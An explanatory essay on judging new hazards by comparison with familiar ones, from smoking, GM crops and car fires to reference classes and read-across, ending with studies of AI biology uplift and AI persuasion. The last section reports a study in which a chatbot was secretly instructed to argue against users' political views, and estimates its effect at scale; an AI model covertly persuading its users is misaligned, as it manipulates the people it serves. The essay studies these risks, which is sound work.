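Even a reliable figure for total harm would not settle whether people should accept that harm. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from what people already tolerate. He compared activities' risk of death per hour with estimates of their benefits, and concluded that people accept risks they choose, such as skiing, that are about 1,000 times as great as those others impose on them.

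Starr's method treats the risks people live with as risks they accept, although people may not know about them or be able to avoid them. His figure of 1,000 also depends on how he sorted the activities and valued their benefits. The figure is better evidence that choice matters to people than of how much it should matter.

In *Analyzing the Daily Risks of Life* (1979), the physicist Richard Wilson listed activities that each raise a person's chance of death by about one in a million, including smoking 1.4 cigarettes, cycling 10 miles, eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter and living within 20 miles of a nuclear plant for 150 years. At Wilson's rate, someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day takes about 14 one-in-a-million risks daily, or some 5,200 a year. Equal odds don't make the risks equally acceptable, because the cyclist chooses to ride and enjoys it, while the plant's neighbour may have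 had no choice. Like the 1975 reactor charts, the list also mixes counted risks with calculated ones.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes two groups of qualities that help explain why people's fears differ from death rates. One is dread, which is greater for hazards that people cannot control, that could kill many at once, or that harm some people while others benefit. The other is unfamiliarity, which is greater for hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. The more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. When members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, they put nuclear power first. Experts, whose rankings followed annual deaths more closely, put it 20th.

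Roth and colleagues found no match between people's judgments and the chemical industry manual's ranking, so even experienced advisers cannot assume they know which comparisons an audience will accept. The test doesn't prove the manual's advice useless in a real dispute, though, because people who live beside a chemical plant may react differently from people who judge statements on paper.

The e-cigarette comparison also shows how hard public reactions are to predict. According to Buss and colleagues, the share of English smokers who think vaping is less harmful than smoking fell from about 40% in 2014 to about 10% in 2025, even though the evidence that it is less harmful grew stronger. The surveys don't show why. News of the American lung injuries may have contributed, as may youth vaping warnings that never mentioned smoking.

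### Are different standards inconsistent?

On one view, people who tolerate a large risk but reject a smaller one are making a mistake that comparisons can help correct. Suppose a government spends £10 million to prevent one death from a frightening chemical, but won't fund road repairs that would prevent a death for every £1 million. If it moved the money to road repairs, it would save nine more people. The mistake can also harm the people who make it. A smoker who refuses to switch to vaping because it seems just as dangerous may die from smoking as a result.

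The opposing view is that different standards reflect factors that a death rate doesn't measure. A patient may reasonably accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation that will probably save their life, yet refuse a far smaller risk from a factory that does nothing for them. The patient consents to the operation, benefits from it and can change their mind beforehand. Someone who breathes the factory's fumes may do none of these, so telling them that surgery is more dangerous does not answer their complaint.

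Consent, benefit and control justify some differences in how we judge risks, but not every difference people feel. The neighbours of a coal plant did not choose its smoke any more than the neighbours of a reactor chose its radiation, so consent is no reason to prefer coal. Control can be an illusion, since a driver who feels safe can still be hit by someone else. Unfamiliarity is a good reason to gather evidence and be cautious in the meantime, but it becomes a weaker reason as the evidence comes in. A fair test is whether people would keep a stricter standard once they knew the size of both risks and what they would give up to keep it.

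For e-cigarettes, both views support treating smokers and non-smokers differently. An adult smoker who switches chooses a smaller risk and benefits from it. A 15-year-old who has never smoked gets little benefit from vaping and may soon find it hard to stop, which weakens any claim that the risk is voluntary. England has banned shops from selling e-cigarettes to under-18s since October 2015, while its health services encourage smokers to switch.

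The fact that society accepts a harm does not make it a safe benchmark for new ones. Suppose regulators approved every product that did 5% as much harm per user as smoking. Twenty such products, each with as many users as cigarettes and none replacing an existing product, would together do as much harm as smoking.

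## How to tell a sound comparison from a misleading one

Comparing vaping with smoking was a good guide for smokers but misled non-smokers. A 1980s comparison of genetically engineered organisms with conventionally bred ones has proved more reliable over three decades of farming.

### Genetically engineered crops

Conventional breeders cross plants and keep the best offspring. Genetic engineers change particular pieces of DNA, and can move a gene between species that would never cross. In 1987, before any engineered crop was on sale, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, concluded that the risks of releasing engineered organisms were "the same in kind" as those of releasing unmodified organisms or organisms modified by other methods. It advised regulators to judge the organism and the environment it would enter, and to ignore the method that produced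 it.

A second Academy committee reached a similar view in 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Genetically Engineered Organisms Not Dangerous, Science Panel Finds*, it called engineered organisms "not inherently dangerous", though it recommended that some microbes carry a "suicide gene" to destroy them after a test. It considered only field tests, not human health or large-scale farming.

"The same in kind" is a weaker claim than "no worse than". Unmodified organisms can do enormous damage in a new place, as rabbits did in Australia. The 1987 committee was therefore telling regulators which questions to ask about an engineered organism, and a particular organism could still turn out to be dangerous.

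Later evidence comes from the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by a 20-member committee from many disciplines. By 2015, farmers were growing engineered crops on about 12% of the world's cropland, including 83% of the land planted with soybeans. The committee found no differences implying that the engineered foods on sale posed a higher risk to human health than their conventional counterparts.

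Part of the evidence came from animal feeding experiments. Many were small or poorly designed, but the committee thought that together they gave sufficient evidence of no harm. Livestock health records from before and after farmers switched to engineered feed also showed no ill effects. For people, the committee compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where engineered food had been common since the mid-1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where it was not. Diagnoses of coeliac disease had risen in the United States, but they began rising before engineered crops arrived, and they rose similarly in Britain. Cancer and autism trends were also similar in the two regions. A very small effect would not be detectable in national statistics, and the committee acknowledged that any new food may have subtle effects that even careful studies miss.

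The environmental findings are more mixed. Some engineered crops make a protein, originally from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), that kills certain insects. Farmers who grow them spray less insecticide, and their fields tend to have a greater variety of insects than sprayed fields of similar conventional crops. The committee found no conclusive evidence that engineered crops had caused environmental problems, but researchers still disagreed about some effects, such as whether the herbicide glyphosate had contributed to the decline of monarch butterflies by killing the milkweed they depend on.

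Most engineered crops can survive glyphosate, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Weeds sprayed with the same herbicide year after year are likely to evolve resistance to it, and by 2016 some had done so in many places. This harm fits the 1987 comparison, because breeders have also produced herbicide-tolerant crops without genetic engineering, and repeated spraying of those fields favours resistant weeds too. But nobody could have discovered the scale of the problem by comparing one engineered plant with one conventional plant, because the scale depends on exposure, meaning how many farmers spray the same chemical and how often.

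Insects can also evolve resistance, and a safeguard made a large difference. US regulators required Bt crops to contain a high dose of the protein and farmers to grow some ordinary plants nearby as a refuge. Insects from the refuge mate with the few resistant survivors, which slows the spread of resistance. The strategy appears to have worked where people followed it. Resistance has appeared on farms that used lower doses or kept no refuge, and in India the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, is now widely resistant to two Bt proteins.

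The comparison held up on health for two main reasons. First, a food's effect on the person eating it depends on what the plant contains, and the breeding method matters only if it changes that. Second, developers had to compare the nutrients and chemicals in each new crop with those in a closely related conventional variety, and test new proteins for signs that they might cause allergies. Regulators call a crop that passes "substantially equivalent", the phrase the FDA also uses for medical devices. But each new crop is compared with a conventional variety, so the standard cannot drop from one engineered product to the next, as it could in the series of devices that led to the ASR XL hip.

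The evidence covers a narrow range of products because only two engineered traits, resistance to insects and to herbicides, were in wide use. The National Academies warned that other traits would probably have different effects. A developer who changes a crop's vitamin content can therefore use the same method of checking, but can't rely on the safety record of the existing crops.

### Electric and petrol car fires

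Available counts suggest that electric cars catch fire less often than petrol cars, although people often worry that the opposite is true. Sweden's civil contingencies agency recorded about 3.8 fires per 100,000 electric and hybrid cars in 2022, compared with 68 per 100,000 cars of all types. The second figure includes arson, and electric cars are newer on average, so the true gap is smaller than 18-fold. But even if arson and vehicle age accounted for three-quarters of the fires in the wider fleet, its rate would still be more than four times as high.

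A battery fire behaves differently from a gasoline fire. A damaged lithium-ion cell can heat itself and set off the cells next to it, a process called thermal runaway. The battery's casing keeps water away from the cells, so firefighters may need far more water, and the battery can reignite hours or days later. The NTSB warned in 2020 that the energy left in a damaged battery can also give rescuers an electric shock. A buyer can reasonably conclude that an electric car is less likely to burn than a gasoline car, but a fire crew that treats the two fires alike may leave behind a car that reignites in the scrapyard.

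### Famous failures and the failure rate

The 737 MAX and the ASR XL are well known because people died or needed second operations. Investigators rarely write long reports about an engineer's comparison that turned out to be right. A list of famous failures therefore shows how comparisons go wrong, but not how often they do.

Suppose people make 1,000 comparisons between new and familiar hazards, and 50 of them prove badly wrong. Journalists and investigators cover half of the failures (25) and one in 200 of the successes (roughly 5). A reader who knows only these 30 cases would think that comparisons fail more than 80% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

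To measure how often comparisons mislead, someone would have to record them as people made them and follow each one. The FDA's clearance records come fairly close to this for medical devices, though recalls miss some failures. No similar records exist for comparisons in public debate, so the only way to judge a new one is to examine it.

### Choosing a reference class

Much of the work of checking a comparison is deciding which past cases to use. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that everything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. If harm occurs at different rates in those classes, the thing has no single obvious probability of causing harm. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

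Suppose a company is about to launch a new type of rocket, and an insurer wants to know how likely it is to fail. These invented figures show how the answer depends on the class:

| Past launches counted | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All launches in ten years | 60 of 1,200 | 5% |
| First launches of new rockets | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| First launches by companies that had flown another rocket | 4 of 16 | 25% |
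| The same, with an engine that had flown before | 0 of 3 | 0% |

The rocket belongs to all four classes. The first class has by far the most data, but consists mostly of proven designs. The last class resembles the new rocket most closely, but its three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here that is probably the 16 launches with a 25% failure rate. But the rule often fails to pick a single class. If first launches of rockets this large had failed 60% of the time, the insurer would have two classes, neither containing the other, and perhaps no past rocket that belongs to both.

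In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that versions of the reference class problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, including those that define it as a degree of belief instead of a frequency. Someone who bases a belief about a rocket's failure on evidence still has to decide which of the rocket's properties to take into account. On Hájek's view, the basic quantity is a conditional probability, such as the chance of failure *given* that this is a first launch. Anyone who quotes a rate should therefore name the class it came from.

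Insurers with thousands of similar customers can group them in several ways and see which grouping best predicts claims. A person judging one new technology cannot run that test, but can estimate the risk using several defensible comparison classes. If the estimates agree, the choice of class hardly matters. If they range from 5% to 45%, reporting only one hides most of the uncertainty.

Statistics alone also cannot identify which properties are relevant. That requires knowledge of what causes failures. The insurer separates first launches from later ones because new designs contain undiscovered faults, but it would not separate white rockets from grey ones just because the white ones had failed slightly more often.

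### What an analogy needs

Philosophers have tried to state when a similarity between two things justifies inferring another. Following John Maynard Keynes and Mary Hesse, they sort the features of the familiar case into three groups: those the new case is known to share, those it is known to lack, and those nobody has checked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls these the positive, negative and neutral analogy. The feature someone wants to infer is always in the unchecked group.

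In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing drugs to relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, resembled morphine chemically and made the tails of mice curve into an S, which only morphine had done before. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed this. Whether it was addictive also still had to be checked, and doctors at first wrongly thought it less addictive than morphine.

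You can't test an analogy by counting similarities, because many of them are irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical structure as "is the same length as", applied to lines. But the fact that swans of the same colour gather in groups gives no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

Hesse required a causal relation between the known similarities and the inferred one. This requirement would rule out most bad analogies, but also some good ones. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Metal points attracted electricity, so Franklin thought they would probably attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the 12 properties and the attraction to points,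 so he added, "Let the experiment be made."

Paul Bartha's 2010 theory is less strict. It requires anyone arguing by analogy to state how the shared features are connected to the inferred one in the familiar case. For a physical hazard, this connection is usually causal. There must also be no known difference that would break the connection in the new case. The comparison between graphite and nanotubes fails this second condition because the body can engulf and clear graphite dust but not long, stiff fibres.

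Bartha's approach also explains why a difference between two cases can strengthen an inference from one to the other. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so in that respect it was less like Antarctica than it is now. But because cold hinders life, the microbes support the idea of life on ancient Mars more strongly than on Mars today. Someone comparing hazards should likewise ask whether each difference raises or lowers the risk.

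John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and thinks each depends on particular facts about the things compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves people with no useful criteria for judging most analogies. The disagreement matters little for comparisons of hazards, because applying Bartha's conditions also means checking particular facts, and the conditions make clear which ones.

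### Borrowing toxicity data

Toxicologists face the same problem because companies sell far more chemicals than anyone has fully tested. They often predict an untested chemical's effects from tests on a similar one, a method called read-across, which saves money and spares laboratory animals. According to *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance*, about three-quarters of the safety files companies have submitted under REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, use read-across for at least one property.

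*Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* (2021) sets the current conditions for using a study of one chemical in place of a missing test on another. The two chemicals must have similar structures, for example because they share a chemical group or break down into similar products. The existing study must adequately cover the main things the missing test would have measured. If the length of exposure matters, the existing study must have lasted about as long as the missing test would have, or longer. The company must also explain why one chemical's properties predict the other's, and supply evidence for the explanation.

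The regulation is stricter about materials made of extremely small particles. A company may not group different nanoscale forms of a substance by molecular structure alone. This rules out the reasoning in the old safety sheets for nanotubes, which used graphite's exposure limit because both materials were carbon.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) assesses these arguments, and its *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) describes two main kinds of explanation. The body may convert both chemicals into the same substance, which then does the harm. Or the chemicals may remain different but act on the body in the same way, in which case the company has to explain the mechanism. ECHA assesses each property separately, so evidence that two chemicals irritate the skin equally does not show that they are equally likely to cause cancer.

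A company may also use data from a chemical that it expects to be *more* harmful than its own. Suppose two solvents damage the liver in the same way, but the body absorbs less of the new one. A limit based on the old solvent should then be stricter than necessary. ECHA requires a scientific reason to expect that the comparison overstates the new chemical's harm. Many public comparisons instead use a mild familiar hazard and give no reason to think that the new one is milder.

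Companies often fail to meet these standards. *Read Across for Toxicological Data Gap Filling* reports that regulators have rejected a significant proportion of submissions. ECHA accepted 49% of 304 read-across arguments in testing proposals that companies submitted between 2008 and August 2023. A rejection means that the company had not justified its prediction, which may still have been correct.

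Researchers can also check predictions against real test results. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* describes a simple check in which researchers took 3,024 chemicals already tested for skin allergy, found the most similar chemical with data for each one, and looked at whether the two results matched. They then repeated this with stricter definitions of "similar".

| Minimum similarity | Chemicals with a close enough neighbour | Neighbour had the same result |
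|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,288 (76%) | 80% |
| 85% | 1,738 (57%) | 84% |
| 90% | 1,189 (39%) | 85% |
| 95% | 525 (17%) | 92% |

At 75% similarity, the method was as accurate as using mouse tests to predict guinea pig tests, or the reverse. At 95% similarity, it agreed with the animal result more often than repeating the same animal test would.

These figures are encouraging but need a baseline. If four-fifths of the chemicals cause no allergy, someone who answered "no allergy" every time would also be right 80% of the time, while missing every dangerous one. A regulator therefore needs to know how many harmful chemicals the method wrongly passes. The table also shows that borrowed data were most accurate for chemicals with a very close relative, but five in six had none. People need borrowed data more when a technology is more novel, but the data are then likely to be less reliable.

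### Forecasting large projects

Reference class forecasting, which Bent Flyvbjerg developed from Kahneman and Tversky's "outside view", depends much less on causes. A planner collects similar past projects, works out how far each went over budget, and uses the whole spread of overruns to adjust the new estimate.

In 2004 Flyvbjerg helped the British government calculate such adjustments. Half of past road projects had overrun by no more than about 15%, and 80% by no more than about 32%. For rail, the figures were 40% and 57%. A planner with a £100 million rail estimate should therefore budget £140 million if an even chance of an overrun is acceptable, or £157 million if only a one-in-five chance is.

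One of the method's first uses was for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated £255 million and added about 25% for contingencies, for a total of about £320 million. The new method gave a budget of £357 million for an even chance of avoiding an overrun and £400 million for an 80% chance. Edinburgh eventually built parts of two planned lines for £776 million, so the outcome isn't a clean test of either estimate, but it gives little reason to think the method was too pessimistic.

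Comparisons across many projects provide better evidence. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke used records of real projects to compare reference class forecasting with two common methods, one based on computer simulation and the other on a project's progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that measuring cost overruns from an early budget counts later changes to a project as forecasting errors. If a city adds two stations to a railway after approving it, the extra cost does not show that anyone misjudged the original design. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the budget at the time of the decision is the right starting point, because politicians relied on that figure. Both approaches are reasonable for different purposes. Flyvbjerg's measure is better for someone deciding whether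 to approve a railway, since projects usually undergo changes like these. However, a generous budget may encourage contractors to spend it, which would make the larger forecast come true.

Read-across can work with a single source chemical because toxicologists explain why it should predict the new chemical's toxicity. Reference class forecasting can work without a detailed explanation because planners have dozens of past projects and know how all of them turned out. Many public comparisons between a new technology and one familiar hazard have neither an explanation nor a large set of outcomes.

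### Eight tests

The following tests draw on these methods and on the errors found in earlier comparisons. Nobody has measured whether people who use this list judge new hazards better, though several of the tests are already routine in toxicology, aviation or road safety.

1. Name the causal path. Write down the steps from each hazard to the harm, and look for any step that would go differently with the new one.
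2. Use one reference class for severity and frequency. Take the number of events and the harm per event from the same group of cases.
3. Match the exposure. Count events over the same unit of activity and in similar conditions, which Tesla's headline comparison for Autopilot did not do. The unit also has to track the harm. The National Academies discouraged researchers from simply comparing the kilograms of herbicide that farmers use, because some herbicides are far more toxic than others.
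4. Check each safeguard against the new hazard. If it depends on a person, ask what that person will notice and how much time they will have, as Boeing should have done more carefully for MCAS.
5. Ask what the record cannot show. A short record says little about rare disasters, as with reactors, and an old record may not apply to the next model.
6. Separate replacement from addition. Find out what people would have done without the new technology, since an e-cigarette can replace a cigarette or add to a non-smoker's risks.
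7. Try rival reference classes. Include at least one that somebody on the other side of the argument would choose.
8. Run the cheapest experiment that could tell the two hazards apart. Decide beforehand which result would count against the comparison.

Judging a comparison by how many tests it passes would be a mistake. It can pass seven of the eight tests and still be useless if the one it fails shows that the main safeguard does not work. The tests apply equally to alarming comparisons. The claim that a power reactor can explode like an atomic bomb fails the first test, because reactor fuel contains too little of the right kind of uranium.

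### The tests applied to drones

Dourado and Hammond's comparison of drones with birds falls short on nearly all of these tests. A drone causes damage differently from a bird because its motor stays solid on impact. The calculation mixed two groups of birds and two kinds of flight hour. Nobody had shown that protections designed for birds would work as well against metal and hard plastic, though most drone operators do try to avoid aircraft.

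Bird-strike records could not show that people would fly drones into the path of firefighting aircraft, as some were already doing at California wildfires in 2015. Drones mostly add to the danger from birds rather than replace it. But a drone that inspects a power line may replace a helicopter with people aboard, and the comparison with birds leaves out that benefit. Drones could also have been compared with large birds specifically, or with the radio-controlled model aeroplanes that hobbyists had flown for decades.

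The cheapest useful experiment would have been to fire a drone motor and an equally heavy lump of gel at identical sheets of aircraft aluminium. If the motor had pierced its sheet and the gel had only dented the other, that result would have been enough to reject the assumption of equal damage, without paying for a whole aircraft or a running engine. Dourado and Hammond could have checked the reference classes and units for even less, using only arithmetic and figures they already had.

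## Comparing AI to search engines, human persuaders and hacking tools

Researchers could compare a new hazard with a familiar one by putting both through the same test, such as firing a drone motor and a lump of gel at the same metal sheet. They have run similar tests on AI chatbots, giving some people a chatbot and others only the internet, and having chatbots and champion debaters argue for the same policies.

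### Chatbots and search engines

Some people worry that AI could help somebody make a biological weapon. A common reply is that a chatbot adds little to what a search engine already offers. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues made this point carefully, arguing that language models, the systems behind chatbots, might only repeat what was already public, and that a lack of information might not be the main obstacle to making a weapon.

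Their method for assessing marginal risk has six steps. The analyst:

1. names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have
2. describes the risk that exists without the model
3. describes the existing defences
4. looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk
5. asks how easily people could defend against the addition
6. states the assumptions and uncertainties.

The first step matters a great deal for biological weapons, because a model that barely helps a student might still help a well-funded laboratory, or the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

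The answer also depends on the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of Beam, a model that the AI company Reflection was preparing to release in November 2026. The trial tested whether Beam gave a novice more help with planning than Kimi K3, another company's model. Reflection treated it as only one piece of evidence, noting that it involved no laboratory work and that the result was not statistically significant. If attackers can already use Kimi K3 freely, comparing Beam with it is a sensible way to estimate what Beam's release would add. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, the total help can grow a little with each release, as failure rates could in a long series of hip implants, so someone also has to compare the newest model with a search engine.

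The first human studies did use the internet as the baseline. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each published one. According to Kapoor and colleagues, neither found that a language model significantly increased people's access to the information an attack would require. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that both studies dealt with planning and finding information. The studies could not show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

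### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

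The researchers had to block search engines' AI summaries to create the internet-only group. Ordinary searches now often include these summaries, so "no worse than a search engine" is a vaguer claim than it was in 2022.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Nine successes are too few to establish that chatbots add nothing. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

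Other results suggest that AI gave modest help. Of the AI users, 69% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

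The effect may have been weak because novices lack tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. If so, better chatbots might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause when they checked the AI users' notebooks and conversations. In one task, participants had to choose materials at a computer before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%.

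The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 AI users who reached this stage had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the models' poor performance at the task was part of the safeguard in 2025, and that protection disappears as they improve.

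### Do written tests predict laboratory success?

Computer-based tests suggest that AI helps novices far more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks and recruited 57 novices, 10 of them from fields such as English and philosophy. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that the novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

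Part of the gap between "four times" and "1.4 times" arises because success rates can't exceed 100%. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even if every AI user had succeeded, their rate would have been only 1.8 times as high. But this limit can't explain the result for the core tasks. Under 7% of the internet group succeeded at those, which left room for a fourfold increase, and the trial's interval rules out an increase that large for those models and users.

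Hong and colleagues suggest that tests overstate the help a novice gets because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. They suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices for this reason. Test material can also be too tidy, since charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, therefore introduces a test based on raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks.

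Written tests were therefore a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory in 2025. But it would be a mistake to treat this gap as a permanent safeguard. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. The trial partly supports this view, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a skill the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. However, 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials.

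### What the developers decided

AI companies have to decide on safeguards before such trials are finished. Anthropic added stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop a weapon. The AI users in Hong and colleagues' trial had access to this model. The trial's results don't show that Anthropic was wrong, because they are consistent with up to a 2.6-fold increase and so can't rule out meaningful help either.

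Anthropic has since made stronger claims. It judges that Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models in 2026, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic called its conclusion about replacing experts "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports the company's finding that a related model, Fable 5, could give a would-be attacker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", which contradicts the claim about search engines.

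These are a company's judgments of its own products, and outsiders can check only some of the evidence. A company might benefit from making its models sound powerful, but strict safeguards annoy paying customers, which is a reason not to exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company changed its filters so that biology questions would trigger a switch to a weaker model about 85% less often.

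The search-engine comparison was reasonable for the models of 2024, and the 2025 trial is fair evidence that AI did not transform what novices could do. The comparison's weakest premise is now the worst-case premise. Citing that trial in late 2026 to show that chatbots add little means applying results from older models to much better ones. Only another laboratory trial could show how much novices would gain from the new models, and Reflection says it has begun such trials.

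### Chatbots and human persuaders

Comparing chatbots to the campaigners, advertisers and fundraisers who already try to change people's minds may understate the risk from newer models. Early research gave the comparison some support. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 which found that AI was about as persuasive as people on average. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments, with 19,145 participants, in which seven newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, contrary to earlier claims.

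*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test. It was first published in June 2026 and covers 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

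The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the policies and researched them in advance. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

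| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group. The AI increased it by 21 pence.

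The AI's advantage came largely from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. Questioning what they hear helps protect listeners from any persuader, but it may work less well against one that makes three times as many claims per conversation.

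Typed conversation between strangers suits a chatbot, and the rules made it harder for human persuaders to compete, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A doorstep canvasser or a trusted friend might do better than these results suggest.

The effects had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the main conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect of either on donations.

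### One conversation or eight weeks

An experiment in which every participant has a political conversation cannot show how often people have such conversations outside it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly measured acceptance.

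Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

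| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income, which came up in only about 3.4% of its conversations. 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen a topic connected with jobs and money and added features to encourage economic questions. Users who received the argument changed their views only slightly, and those with more opportunities to hear it changed no more than the rest.

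The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many covert users had last seen the argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This group was not randomly chosen, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that some of the gap arose because the argument's effect faded over time.

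Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect. That follows for one user at a time, but a company can give a covert instruction to every user at once. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users. If covert argument shifts support by 1 percentage point among all of them, 100,000 people change sides. An open conversation shifts 21 of every 100 people who have one, so the total depends on how many do:

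| Share of users who have an open conversation | People who change sides |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10,500 |
| 1% | 21,000 |
| 5% | 105,000 |
| 20% | 420,000 |

On these figures, the covert instruction changes more minds unless about one user in 20 has an open political conversation. But the true covert effect could be zero, and few topics will come up as naturally as money and work. Covert persuasion is also risky for the company, because users rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, and outside auditors could look for changes in its answers to the same questions.

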